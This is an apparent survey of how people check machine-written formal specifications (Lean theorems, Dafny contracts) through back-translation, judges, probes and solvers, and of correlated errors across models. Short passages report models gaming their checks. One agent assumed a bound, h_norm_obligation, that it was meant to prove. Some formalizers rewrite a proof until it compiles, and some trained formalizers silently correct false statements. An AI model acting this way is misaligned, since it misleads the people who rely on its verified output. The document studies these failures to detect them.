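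Feedback from Lean can lead a model to produce more formalizations that compile but are wrong, because a model that keeps editing until Lean reports no errors can easily lose part of the meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 formalize 227 statements from university textbooks, with and without access to Lean's error messages. They accepted a result if it compiled and two direct judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. With the error messages, the number that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number accepted rose only from 45 to 127, so the number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76.

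### Five wrong statements and how they read

The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, "compact" means closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh give two wrong Lean versions, renamed here:

```
theorem maybeEmpty {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) : ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
theorem swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
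    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) : ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

`maybeEmpty` doesn't assume that K is nonempty, so it is false when K is the empty set. `swapped` has its quantifiers in the wrong order, which makes it trivial, since you can always choose x = y.

Two more examples come from Zhang and colleagues. In one textbook statement, a non-empty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. In the other textbook statement, an analytic function g has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and takes every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. For each loop in the domain, the Lean version requires only that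 some loop at g(x) can shrink this way, even if it isn't the image of the original loop. A constant loop satisfies this, so the condition always holds.

In the last example, from *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent formalized part of a textbook on differential equations. Its version of Theorem 514A adds an assumption, `h_norm_obligation`, that bounds the norm of a matrix. The name suggests that the agent was supposed to prove this bound and assumed it instead.

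The back-translations in this table are illustrations of what a careful blind translator might write:

| Lean statement | Blind back-translation | Does it reveal the error? | Is the Lean statement provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `maybeEmpty` | A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum there | No | No |
| `swapped` | For every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes | Yes |
| Matrices | A non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity | No | No |
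| Logarithm | … and for every loop at x, there is a loop at g(x) that shrinks to a point | Yes, if the reader is careful | No |
| Theorem 514A | Suppose also that the norm of the matrix is bounded … | Yes | Yes |

The two errors that the back-translation hides both make the theorem false, so a failed proof attempt may reveal them. They could still do damage in a project that states theorems and builds on them before proving them. A literal back-translation does reveal the errors in the two provable statements, which a proof attempt wouldn't.

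A judge that rejects every added assumption would reject the correct Lean version of the extreme value theorem and accept the wrong one, `maybeEmpty`. The textbook omits the assumption that the set is non-empty because readers take it for granted. The correct Lean version has to include it, so its back-translation contains an assumption that the textbook lacks, while the back-translation of `maybeEmpty` matches the textbook exactly.

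For the matrices, the translator would have to write "closed under inverses, where a matrix without an inverse has inverse 0". Even the three human reviewers, who could read the Lean, disagreed about this formalization, giving it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and Gemini gave it 10.

### Auditing a textbook on numerical analysis

Meek and colleagues used blind back-translation to audit entire projects. Their agent had formalized and proved 84 of the 175 statements in J. C. Butcher's *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, a book on a subject that Lean's library barely covers. It had formalized another 12 without finishing the proofs. The audit covered 95 of the agent's statements, along with the published output of two other systems, M2F and RepoProver.

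DeepSeek V4 Pro received the kind, name and Lean text of each statement, without any proof, and wrote the back-translation. A model from another developer, gpt-oss-120b, compared it with the textbook statement and the prose just before that statement, where authors often put their assumptions. The judge had to answer two questions:

| Does the back-translation imply the textbook statement? | Does the textbook statement imply the back-translation? | Verdict |
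|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Yes | No | Stronger |
| No | Yes or no | Different |

The audit treats "stronger" as acceptable, because you can use a more general theorem wherever you need the textbook's. An added assumption makes a theorem weaker, so the answer to the first question is no, unless several Lean statements together cover the textbook's cases. Any two true theorems imply each other in the strict logical sense, so the rubric also requires the two statements to be similar in meaning.

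For comparison, DeepSeek also judged the Lean statements directly. The last column counts "faithful" and "stronger" as the same verdict:

| Project | Statements judged directly | "Different", direct judge | "Different", round trip | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butcher's textbook | 95 | 42% | 40% | 72.6% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% | 74.7% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% | 78.4% |

The two methods reject almost the same share of statements but often disagree about which ones. On Butcher's textbook, the direct judge rejected 40 statements and the round trip rejected 38, but the published agreement rate implies that only 26 were rejected by both. Two judges who rejected statements at random, at the same rates as these methods, would agree about 52% of the time on Butcher's textbook, 62% on M2F and 70% on RepoProver. Meek and colleagues argue that the agreement between the methods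 makes it less likely that the high error rates come from the judges. The agreement supports this slightly, but whether any particular theorem was formalized wrongly remains very uncertain.

Two of the researchers checked 20 of the direct judge's verdicts on Butcher's textbook. They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. That would put the project's true error rate at about a third, which is still very high given that its final code has no unfinished proofs. Nobody checked the round trip's verdicts, so it is unknown which method was right about the 26 statements where they disagreed.

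The eight confirmed errors followed three patterns:

- **Missing parts.** Definition 312A introduces three kinds of weights, but the Lean version defines only one.
- **Added assumptions.** The Lean version of Theorem 520B assumes, for example, that something is invertible when the textbook doesn't.
- **Restricted range.** Theorem 550A is about n × n matrices for every n. The agent proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7.

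A literal back-translation would show all of these. An error like the one about matrix inverses would be less likely to show, because the translator's prompt asked for a statement "as it would appear in a textbook" and told it to leave out Lean's encodings. These instructions make the prose easier to compare, but a textbook would not mention that a non-invertible matrix has inverse 0 in Lean.

The M2F result means something different from the others because, for all but 30 of its statements, the "textbook" text was a comment that M2F had written above the Lean code. The audit therefore mostly compared M2F's Lean with M2F's own description of it, and about a quarter of the statements still failed.

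### The Navier–Stokes objection

Bastounis and colleagues are mainly concerned with proofs. In one example, they wrote a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write that argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof that used the factorization (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead. Lean accepted it, but this was no evidence for the original argument. The same problem arises whenever a system revises its Lean code until it compiles, because the revisions can replace the argument.

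Besides the lemma that needs m + 4 derivatives on paper and m + 5 in Lean, they describe one other mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. A bound in the paper depends only on the size of the difference between two velocity fields. The Lean version also depends on the gradient of that difference and has a different proof.

Translating the Lean back into English and comparing it with the original can find errors, but it can't guarantee that there are none. As Bastounis and colleagues argue, you would still have to show that the back-translation is faithful to the Lean and matches the original argument, which is the same problem in the other direction. A literal translation would preserve both "m + 5 derivatives" and "(x − 1)²(x + 1)", which visibly differ from the original. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which parts of the Navier–Stokes paper they suspected, it found each of the two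 mismatches in just over three minutes.

The objection also matters less for theorem statements than for proofs. If the main theorem is stated faithfully, Lean's check establishes it even if some lemmas were formalized wrongly. You need to compare every lemma only if you want to know whether the paper's own argument works.

They also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their example defines a number as the least n for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. If there is no such n, the definition is meaningless and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. But no program can decide in general whether such an n exists, even if it could solve the halting problem. A back-translator can avoid this decision by writing "the least such n, or 0 if there is none" and leaving the reader to check whether the textbook showed that n exists.

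### Errors hidden in definitions

Bastounis and colleagues wrote a Lean version of that example, simplified here, in which the equation is a + b = n:

```
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ a b : ℕ, a + b ≠ n
noncomputable def least : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (least + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The equation a + b = n always has a solution (a = n, b = 0), so no n is the least without a solution, and r shouldn't exist. A translator who sees only the theorem writes "(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", which looks fine. Adding the definitions of r and `least` doesn't help, because the translation then reads "the least n for which a + b = n has no solution", just as in the textbook. The error appears only in the library's definition of `sInf`, which returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers.

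A back-translator should therefore unfold every definition that belongs to the project until only library terms are left. It can usually take the library's definitions as correct, but it has to mention any default value that could matter. This takes less work than the size of a project might suggest, because a theorem's meaning depends on the definitions in its statement, not on the lemmas in its proof, and each definition needs only one translation no matter how many theorems use it.

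Lean infers some of a statement's meaning, so the source text doesn't show all of it. Zhang and colleagues describe a statement by Claude Opus 5.5 meant to count the group structures on a set of n elements, treating isomorphic ones as the same. Lean compared the structures using the default multiplication on that set instead of each structure's own. As a result, the statement implies that every n has only one structure, although the theorem's formula gives two for n = 4. To catch this, a back-translator would have to see the statement with Lean's inferred parts printed out.

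In the audit of Butcher's textbook, the back-translator didn't see the definitions behind a theorem. The audit judged definitions separately, but a wrong definition didn't affect the verdict on theorems that used it. Judging a definition on its own can also be misleading. Butcher calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant bounds the size of all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, so it defines what it means for a matrix to be power-bounded *by M*. The direct judge called this different, while the researchers considered it faithful because a later theorem can add "there exists an M". Checking whether the later theorems do add it requires reading them.

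Large projects need to check statements during formalization as well as at the end. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean development of more than 994,000 lines that covers parts of the classification of finite simple groups. One agent formalizes each definition or theorem from the literature. A separate reviewer then compares the result with the source and its surrounding text, and either approves it or sends it back. After approval, only a special agent that repairs conflicts between sources or earlier formalizations can change a definition or a theorem's statement. Other agents can still replace a theorem's proof.

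In one of the sources, reviewers sent back 11 of the 14 sections the first time. In a pilot with ten items, six translations were correct without review, nine with review, and all ten after the system had improved its own reviewing instructions. Ten items are too few to estimate an error rate. Nie and colleagues don't use back-translation, but find wrong definitions when later theorems fail to work with them. This method is less likely to catch a definition that makes the next proof too easy than one that makes it impossible.

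Review by other models can miss serious errors. Bastounis and colleagues write that in 2026 Meta announced Lean translations of 26 textbooks, which it had checked for faithfulness mainly with AI systems. One Lean user examined a book in which Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find any formalized statement without a fatal error.

### Which errors do checkers catch?

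The tests in which Mohammad and Sheikh found back-translation slightly worse than a direct judge also give results by type of planted error. These are the shares caught for three of the types:

| Error in | Back-translation | Direct judge | Failure to find a proof | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 66% | 74% | 46% | 94% |
| Assumptions | 61% | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Types of variables | 40% | 42% | 18% | 66% |

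Trying to prove the statement caught about as many errors in assumptions as back-translation did, which makes sense because dropping an assumption often makes a theorem false. It caught far fewer errors of the other two kinds than back-translation did.

The researchers' own method uses probes, which are small statements that should or shouldn't follow from the textbook's theorem. A model writes and formalizes them, and Lean tests whether they follow from the candidate. For example, one theorem is that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. One candidate left out "closed", and a probe about 1/x on the open interval (0, 1) refuted it. Lean uses the actual definitions when it tests a probe, so this method could also reveal an error inside a definition that was never given to the back-translator.

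Probes can miss an error that is obvious in prose. In one case, the theorem was that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, but the candidate was about monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The candidate passed all the probes, although a blind back-translation would have contained the word "monoid". A separate check of the types flagged the change, which Mohammad and Sheikh treat as a difference in convention. But the monoid version is false. Adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers is a homomorphism that sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

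Another way to catch a missing assumption is to score assumptions and conclusions separately. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, do this in a system that looks for the first mistake in a written proof. It uses a Lean result as strong evidence only if the Lean statement is faithful to the step in question. With scores from 0 to 1 for the premises (P), the conclusion (C) and the statement as a whole (H), faithfulness is

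√(P × C) × H.

A statement with a perfect conclusion but only 0.25 for its premises therefore scores at most 0.5. On 350 olympiad problems, the system identified the first mistake, or correctly found none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 judging directly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the faithfulness score, because the system also breaks proofs into much smaller steps.

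*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested the formalizers themselves. A model altered 12,784 correct steps from mathematical arguments to make each one false. A faithful formalizer should turn a false step into a false Lean statement, so if Lean can prove the result, the formalizer has silently corrected the mistake. In one example that starts from 3^x = 5, the alteration replaced 45 with 51. The formalizer Kimina kept the 51 but made x a natural number, although it had made x a real number when formalizing the correct step. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so anything follows from that assumption. A back-translation that included "let x be a natural number" would reveal this, but in the tests by Mohammad and Sheikh, back-translation caught changes of type less often than any other error.

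The four specially trained formalizers made silent corrections more often than Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus did. Of the specially trained formalizers, Goedel was the best at preserving true steps and generally the worst at preserving false ones. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce provable statements encourages silent corrections. Their test can't detect when a true theorem has turned into a different true one, such as one about primes instead of odd numbers.

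People's judgments provide another labelled test, though people make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers assess 59 formalizations by the system Aristotle. The pair of direct judges agreed with the reviewers' majority on 54 of them, and the reviewers considered 44 of the 46 accepted statements faithful. In a separate review of rejected statements, the majority approved one that was false because it lacked the assumption a ≤ b.

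They then had GPT-5.2 judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 statements that had compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these and found translation errors in only 4, though this review missed about one error in six on statements that people had labelled. Most of the other rejections were GPT-5.2's mistakes, and some came from textbook statements that were ambiguous or wrong.

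This is what you would expect when the formalizer gets better and the judge doesn't. If d and f are again the chances of flagging an unfaithful and a faithful statement, and a share e of the statements are unfaithful, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

ed / (ed + (1 − e)f).

If a check rejects 90% of wrong statements (d) and 10% of correct ones (f), 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the statements are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong. Blind back-translation has the same problem. With 1% of the statements wrong, about one alarm in 15 would be real at the rates claimcheck achieved on Lean statements with planted errors.

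## When do both translations repeat the same error?

A false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's reading time, but a wrong specification that passes can do more harm than one nobody checked, because people stop looking for the error. The main objection to round trips is that wrong specifications could pass often. A model that misinterprets a requirement may repeat the mistake when translating back, and the check then finds no discrepancy. The strength of this objection depends on which step went wrong, because one kind of comparison misses some errors that another catches.

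### Four errors in one refund rule

Suppose a shop's requirement is "Refund an item if the customer returns it within 30 days and has the receipt; otherwise refuse." A faithful postcondition is:

```
ensures refund <==> days <= 30 && hasReceipt
```

T1 might omit the receipt condition and write `refund <==> days <= 30`. An accurate T2 turns this into "refund any item returned within 30 days", and an accurate T3 turns that sentence back into the same formula, so the solver finds no difference. Amrollahi and colleagues list this case among the limitations of their loop and describe it as an omission that T3 reproduces, though T3 correctly formalized the sentence it received. Prose comparison can catch the error because it compares the back-translation with the original requirement, which mentions a receipt, but only if the judge notices the omission.

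Suppose T1 makes the same mistake, but T2 was trained on many refund policies and adds the receipt. (The method probably still takes `hasReceipt` as an input, which strongly suggests the missing condition.) The prose now matches the requirement, so the prose comparison passes. Formula comparison can still catch the error if T3 formalizes the repaired sentence correctly. The solver then returns a customer who comes back after 10 days without a receipt, whom the two formulas treat differently. However, T3's input is almost the same sentence from which T1 dropped the receipt. If T3 is the same model as T1, it may drop the receipt again, and then both comparisons pass.

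An error in translating "within 30 days" can also survive the round trip. T1 translates the phrase as `days < 30`, T2 translates that back to "within 30 days", and T3 produces `days < 30` again. Both the sentences and the formulas match, but a customer who returns an item on day 30 gets no refund. If T2 had produced "in fewer than 30 days", a reader could have objected.

Finally, a clerk may mistype the purchase date, so that `days` is −3. The requirement, the contract and the code all grant a refund. The shop's owner would surely want the program to reject such a date, but she didn't think of it, and comparing the three texts won't reveal the omission.

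| Error | Formula comparison | Prose comparison | Three-way cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 drops the receipt, T2 and T3 are accurate | Passes | Can catch it | Catches it unless the model drops the receipt again |
| T1 drops the receipt, T2 puts it back | Catches it unless T3 drops the receipt again | Passes | Catches it unless the model drops the receipt again |
| T1 and T3 both exclude day 30 | Passes | Passes if T2 repeats the phrase | Catches it if the code allows day 30 |
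| No text deals with impossible dates | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The three-way cross-check does better on a dropped receipt because it formalizes the original docstring a second time, and the docstring still mentions the receipt.

T1 can also repair a false statement. Zhang and colleagues found four textbook statements in their set that were false as written. Claude Opus 5.5 added assumptions that made three of them true, such as that both factors of a product X × Y are non-empty, while GPT-6 Astra translated them literally. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected those three repairs and gave the literal versions full marks, but on the fourth statement it accepted the repair and rejected the literal version. A mathematician might welcome a repair, but only if the back-translation mentions it. If T2 omits "non-empty" as too obvious to state, the statement's author never learns that the original was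 false.

### Clover's probability model

Sun and colleagues give a theoretical argument for Clover in an appendix, and it shows where shared errors come in. The argument covers one check at a time. Take the check in which GPT-4 reads a docstring x and writes a contract, and Clover accepts if that contract is equivalent to the contract y under test. Treat equivalent contracts as one contract, and call the one that GPT-4 is most likely to write for x its preferred translation. The argument then uses five numbers:

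- c₁ is the chance that y is the preferred translation when x and y really are consistent. Sun and colleagues assume that it is close to 1.
- c₀ is the same chance when x and y are inconsistent. They assume that it is close to 0.
- l is the least share of the time that GPT-4 writes its preferred translation, perhaps 30%.
- u is the greatest share of the time that it writes any other single contract, which they assume is negligible.
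- p_c is the chance that the limits l and u hold for a given pair, which they assume is close to 1.

They also assume that the equivalence test never errs and that each docstring is consistent with only one contract. The second assumption rules out ambiguous requirements.

A consistent pair then passes with probability at least

l · p_c · c₁.

An inconsistent pair can pass in three ways. The wrong contract may be the one GPT-4 prefers, in which case the argument counts it as always passing. It may be some other contract that GPT-4 happens to write, with probability at most u. Or the limits may fail for this pair, and the argument again counts it as passing. Together these give a probability of at most

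c₀ + (1 − c₀) · p_c · u + (1 − c₀)(1 − p_c).

With invented but favourable values, p_c = 0.99 and u = 0.01, the bound is 2% when c₀ is 0, 7% when c₀ is 5%, and 26% when c₀ is 25%. With l = 0.3 and c₁ = 0.95, the guaranteed rate for consistent pairs is 28%. So at c₀ = 25%, the theorem only barely guarantees that Clover accepts right contracts more often than wrong ones. Even if GPT-4 were predictable enough to bring u to 0 and p_c to 1, the bound would not fall below c₀.

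Sun and colleagues suggest widening the gap by repeating the check and accepting if any attempt succeeds. This works for consistent pairs, but if GPT-4 writes the wrong contract 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing it at least once.

So everything depends on c₀, which depends on where the wrong contracts come from. If a researcher introduces an error into a correct contract by hand, the result will rarely match what GPT-4 would have written, so c₀ will be small. If GPT-4 wrote the contract, the wrong contracts include those where its preferred translation is wrong. For example, the model's preferred translation might be right for 90 easy requirements and wrong for 10 hard ones. Suppose it writes its preferred translation 90% of the time, and happens to be right in the one hard case where it writes something else. It then produces 18 wrong contracts, 9 from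 slips on easy requirements and 9 from its preferred translations of hard ones. c₀ is 50%, even though the model is right 82% of the time.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* reports a case where a model's most frequent translation was wrong. Qwen3.6-Flash formalized a programming task 30 times. The task was to return the last position in an array where an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The most common formula, which appeared in 8 samples, always allows −1 as an answer. Only 5 samples were correct. At those rates, two independent samples are about two and a half times as likely to agree on that wrong formula as on the right one.

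Clover's own experiments are more encouraging. Clover accepted none of the wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote itself, although the Dafny verifier alone may have caught many of them. GPT-4's usual reading of a textbook program is also probably right nearly every time. Sun and colleagues planted only faults that pass the verifier, so they expect natural mistakes to be easier to reject. However, a model's own misreadings could be harder to reject than the planted faults.

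### The class that Clover's tests left out

Even c₀ = 0 would not help with the mistyped date, because the docstring and contract there are consistent. Sun and colleagues classified possible faults by which of the three texts are wrong, but did not test the class they call C7, in which all three are wrong. They reasoned that if the three texts disagree, the result should be easier to reject than the faults they tested, and if the texts agree, the result is a correct program for some other requirement.

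Both reasons make sense when the docstring is the requirement. But if a user types a request and a model writes the docstring, the contract and the code, the model may have misunderstood the request before writing any of them. Clover would then be comparing three outputs that share the same misunderstanding.

In the appendix, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover cannot detect an edge case that all three texts miss. They argue that this will be rare, because language models learn from so much human writing that they mostly understand things as people do, and they say they have not seen it in their experiments. Their example is a model that mistakes a sorting algorithm for one that finds a maximum. That error must be very rare, but excluding day 30 or forgetting an impossible date is much more common. People make these mistakes too, so learning from human writing doesn't necessarily prevent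 them. The experiments are also weak evidence, since they planted no such errors and used docstrings as the standard of correctness.

### What a few shared errors do to the result

Amster and colleagues found that claimcheck flagged 94.5% of wrong Dafny contracts and passed 91.7% of right ones. Suppose a check with these rates is run on 1,000 specifications, of which 200 are wrong (an invented figure). It would pass 11 wrong specifications and about 734 right ones, so the share that are wrong would fall from 20% before the check to about 1.5% among those that pass.

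Now suppose that a quarter of the 200 wrong specifications contain shared errors, which always pass the check. The check still flags 94.5% of the other 150 and misses about 8. With the 50 shared errors, about 58 of the roughly 792 specifications that pass are wrong, or 7%.

| Share of errors that always pass | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 12.6% |

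A better judge of the same kind makes little difference. If it caught every error that wasn't shared and still passed 91.7% of the right specifications, the 7.4% would fall only to 6.4%. Shared errors were a quarter of the mistakes before the check and are 50 of the 58 that remain after it, so a second check that also missed shared errors would remove very few.

A benchmark of planted errors would not reveal any of this, because the errors come from a person or a script, not from the model that does the checking. The one-quarter figure is a guess, and the round-trip experiments don't measure it. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether different programmers, or different models, make the same mistakes.

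### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

N-version programming was meant to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. Its theory assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Working separately, the students used the same specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment, and each version had to pass 200 random tests.

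Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

In one shared mistake, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is 0. Like the empty list, this case is easy to forget, and the programmers missed it without copying each other or being misled by the specification.

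About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the faults unique to one program but leave the common misconceptions behind. The same could happen with machine-written specifications. A model that revises its contract until Dafny accepts it removes many syntax errors and random slips, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones another translator would also make.

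They concluded only that N-version programming is less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. A recent replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, supports this. They gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models, and 48 of the agents' programs, in Python, Rust and Pascal, passed the initial tests. On a million further tests there were 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible trios never failed.

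Voting among programs works partly because two sound programs can outvote a faulty one. A formula comparison has only two formulas, so if both contain the same mistake, no third formula can outvote it.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models share errors at least as often as students do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

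After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers a little more often than two from different companies, by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, whoever made them. Even models from different companies may be effectively the same. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

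The results look similar for law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, since they offer only a few wrong options, which are written to be tempting. A formalizer can make many more kinds of error, so two models that both fail are less likely to produce the same wrong formula by chance.

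These results also bear on self-preference, the tendency of model judges to favour text they wrote. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. Removing names and disguising the style might stop a judge from recognizing its own work, but would not prevent this effect. For example, a judge that interprets "within 30 days" as fewer than 30 days will approve `days < 30` regardless of its source.

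### Changing the model

The simplest remedy is to use one model for T1 and another for the later steps. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for something stronger than this, an external specification, on the grounds that an author and a reviewer from one model family are "two samples from the same prior" and will miss nearly the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much a change of family helps when two models judge whether simple claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then they both accept the same false claim with probability

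p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, and 20% if they always erred together. Using a simple classifier that reads each model's internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. If each model accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36. A more accurate partner from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another.

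The measured figure fell from 9.8% within model families to 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Judging whether 61 is larger than 72 is very different from formalizing a statute, and all 15 models were open, so the exact figures may not carry over. But these results don't support treating a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

The round-trip experiments provide little evidence about this remedy. Using Gemini as both translator and judge hardly changed claimcheck's results, but Gemini hadn't written the specifications, so that run couldn't show whether a model approves its own misreadings. Having Claude diagnose GPT's failed loops on the Texas statutes produced more agreement between formulas, but formulas can also agree because they share an error.

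### Changing what the translator sees or writes

Hiding the requirement from T2 counters silent repair, and it helped claimcheck catch more defects. But a translator can still recognize a refund policy or a sorting routine and describe the usual version instead of the one it was given. Hiding the requirement also doesn't change how T1 and T3 interpret a phrase.

A rule-based translator, like the one Ranta describes for theorem statements, gives the best protection against two of the four errors in the refund rule, provided that somebody then compares the prose with the requirement. It uses no knowledge of what refund policies usually contain, so it would never put the missing receipt condition back. It would also translate `days < 30` as "the number of days is less than 30" instead of "within 30 days", a phrase that can hide the error.

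The paper on contrapuntal languages uses the same model for both translations but changes the notation. The model first writes sample formulas for the task. A program cuts them into fragments and builds two small languages from these, choosing the cuts so that the same formula has a differently shaped syntax tree in each. The model then formalizes the requirement separately in both languages, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Since the model can't reuse the structure of one formula in the other, it is less likely to repeat a mistake.

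In the array task, this led to the correct formula where voting chose the wrong one. Having two languages wasn't enough by itself, because when the researchers built each language from a random half of the samples, the right formula appeared in only one of them and the wrong formula appeared in both. On two sets of programming problems, the full method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best of direct generation, voting and a round trip. The method seems best suited to mistakes in building a formula, because a model that misinterprets "within 30 days" as excluding day 30 can repeat that error in any notation.

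### Asking for evidence from outside

The most useful result of comparing two formulas is a solver's counterexample, but the solver can't produce one for an error that both formulas share. You can still use the solver to check one formula alone, for instance whether it ever allows a refund without a receipt. However, someone has to think of the question and know the right answer.

Gorbett and colleagues automate such questions by showing both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and the check can detect it without knowing which claim is true. The check misses the error if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", because their answers are wrong but consistent. It would likewise miss a translator that always excludes day 30. After correcting for the models' tendency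 to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the setting.

Running tests can expose any of the four errors, as long as the expected results don't come from the same misreading. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if a coding agent misunderstands the requirement, its tests will confirm the misunderstanding. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't read the first one's code, explanations or tests, and even then two agents built on the same model may misread the requirement in the same way. The Codeforces tests for Verus specifications are much less prone to this problem, because some of them come from rival programmers.

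Tests of a specification also need to include wrong outputs. Qwen's most common formula in the array task accepts every right answer, and fails only when tested with a wrong −1 that it should reject. In the shop, the equivalent would be a list of past returns, including refusals, that the staff had decided by hand. A return on day 30 would show whether "within" includes that day, and a mistyped date would reveal a case that none of the texts cover.

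## What happens when round-trip agreement becomes a data filter or a training reward?

Training a model to formalize mathematics takes many pairs of matching English and formal statements, and people have written few of them. Researchers use back-translation to make such pairs, filter out bad ones, choose among candidates and, most recently, reward a model during training. If a check decides what a model learns from, a mistake it misses may affect more than one specification, because the model may learn to repeat it.

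### Why formal to English is the easier direction

In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's Codex translated 150 competition problems into Isabelle, and 38 of the translations (25%) were perfect. An Isabelle expert also picked 38 theorems, lemmas and definitions for Codex to translate into English, and 29 of those translations (76%) were more or less correct.

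The gap is partly an artefact, because the statements were different and the standard for English was looser. Wu and colleagues assumed that a reader would supply obvious context, so they accepted a translation that placed two points in the same connected component of the plane, when the theorem was about the plane with a curve removed. The whole plane has only one component, so the English condition is always true. A mathematician will correct this while reading, but a round trip meant to find weak assumptions needs the translation to be right.

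A fairer comparison uses the same problems in both directions. Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023), in *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, cite a test on 371 university-level problems in which Codex correctly translated 62.3% into English and correctly formalized 13.4%. They attribute the difference to details that English can leave out but a formal statement needs. For example, an English problem can say that the two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0, x₁ and x₂, add up to 3. A formalizer has to add that x₁ ≠ x₂, while a translator into English can drop it. Back-translation still isn't reliable. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), human annotators rated 80% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations into English as successful.

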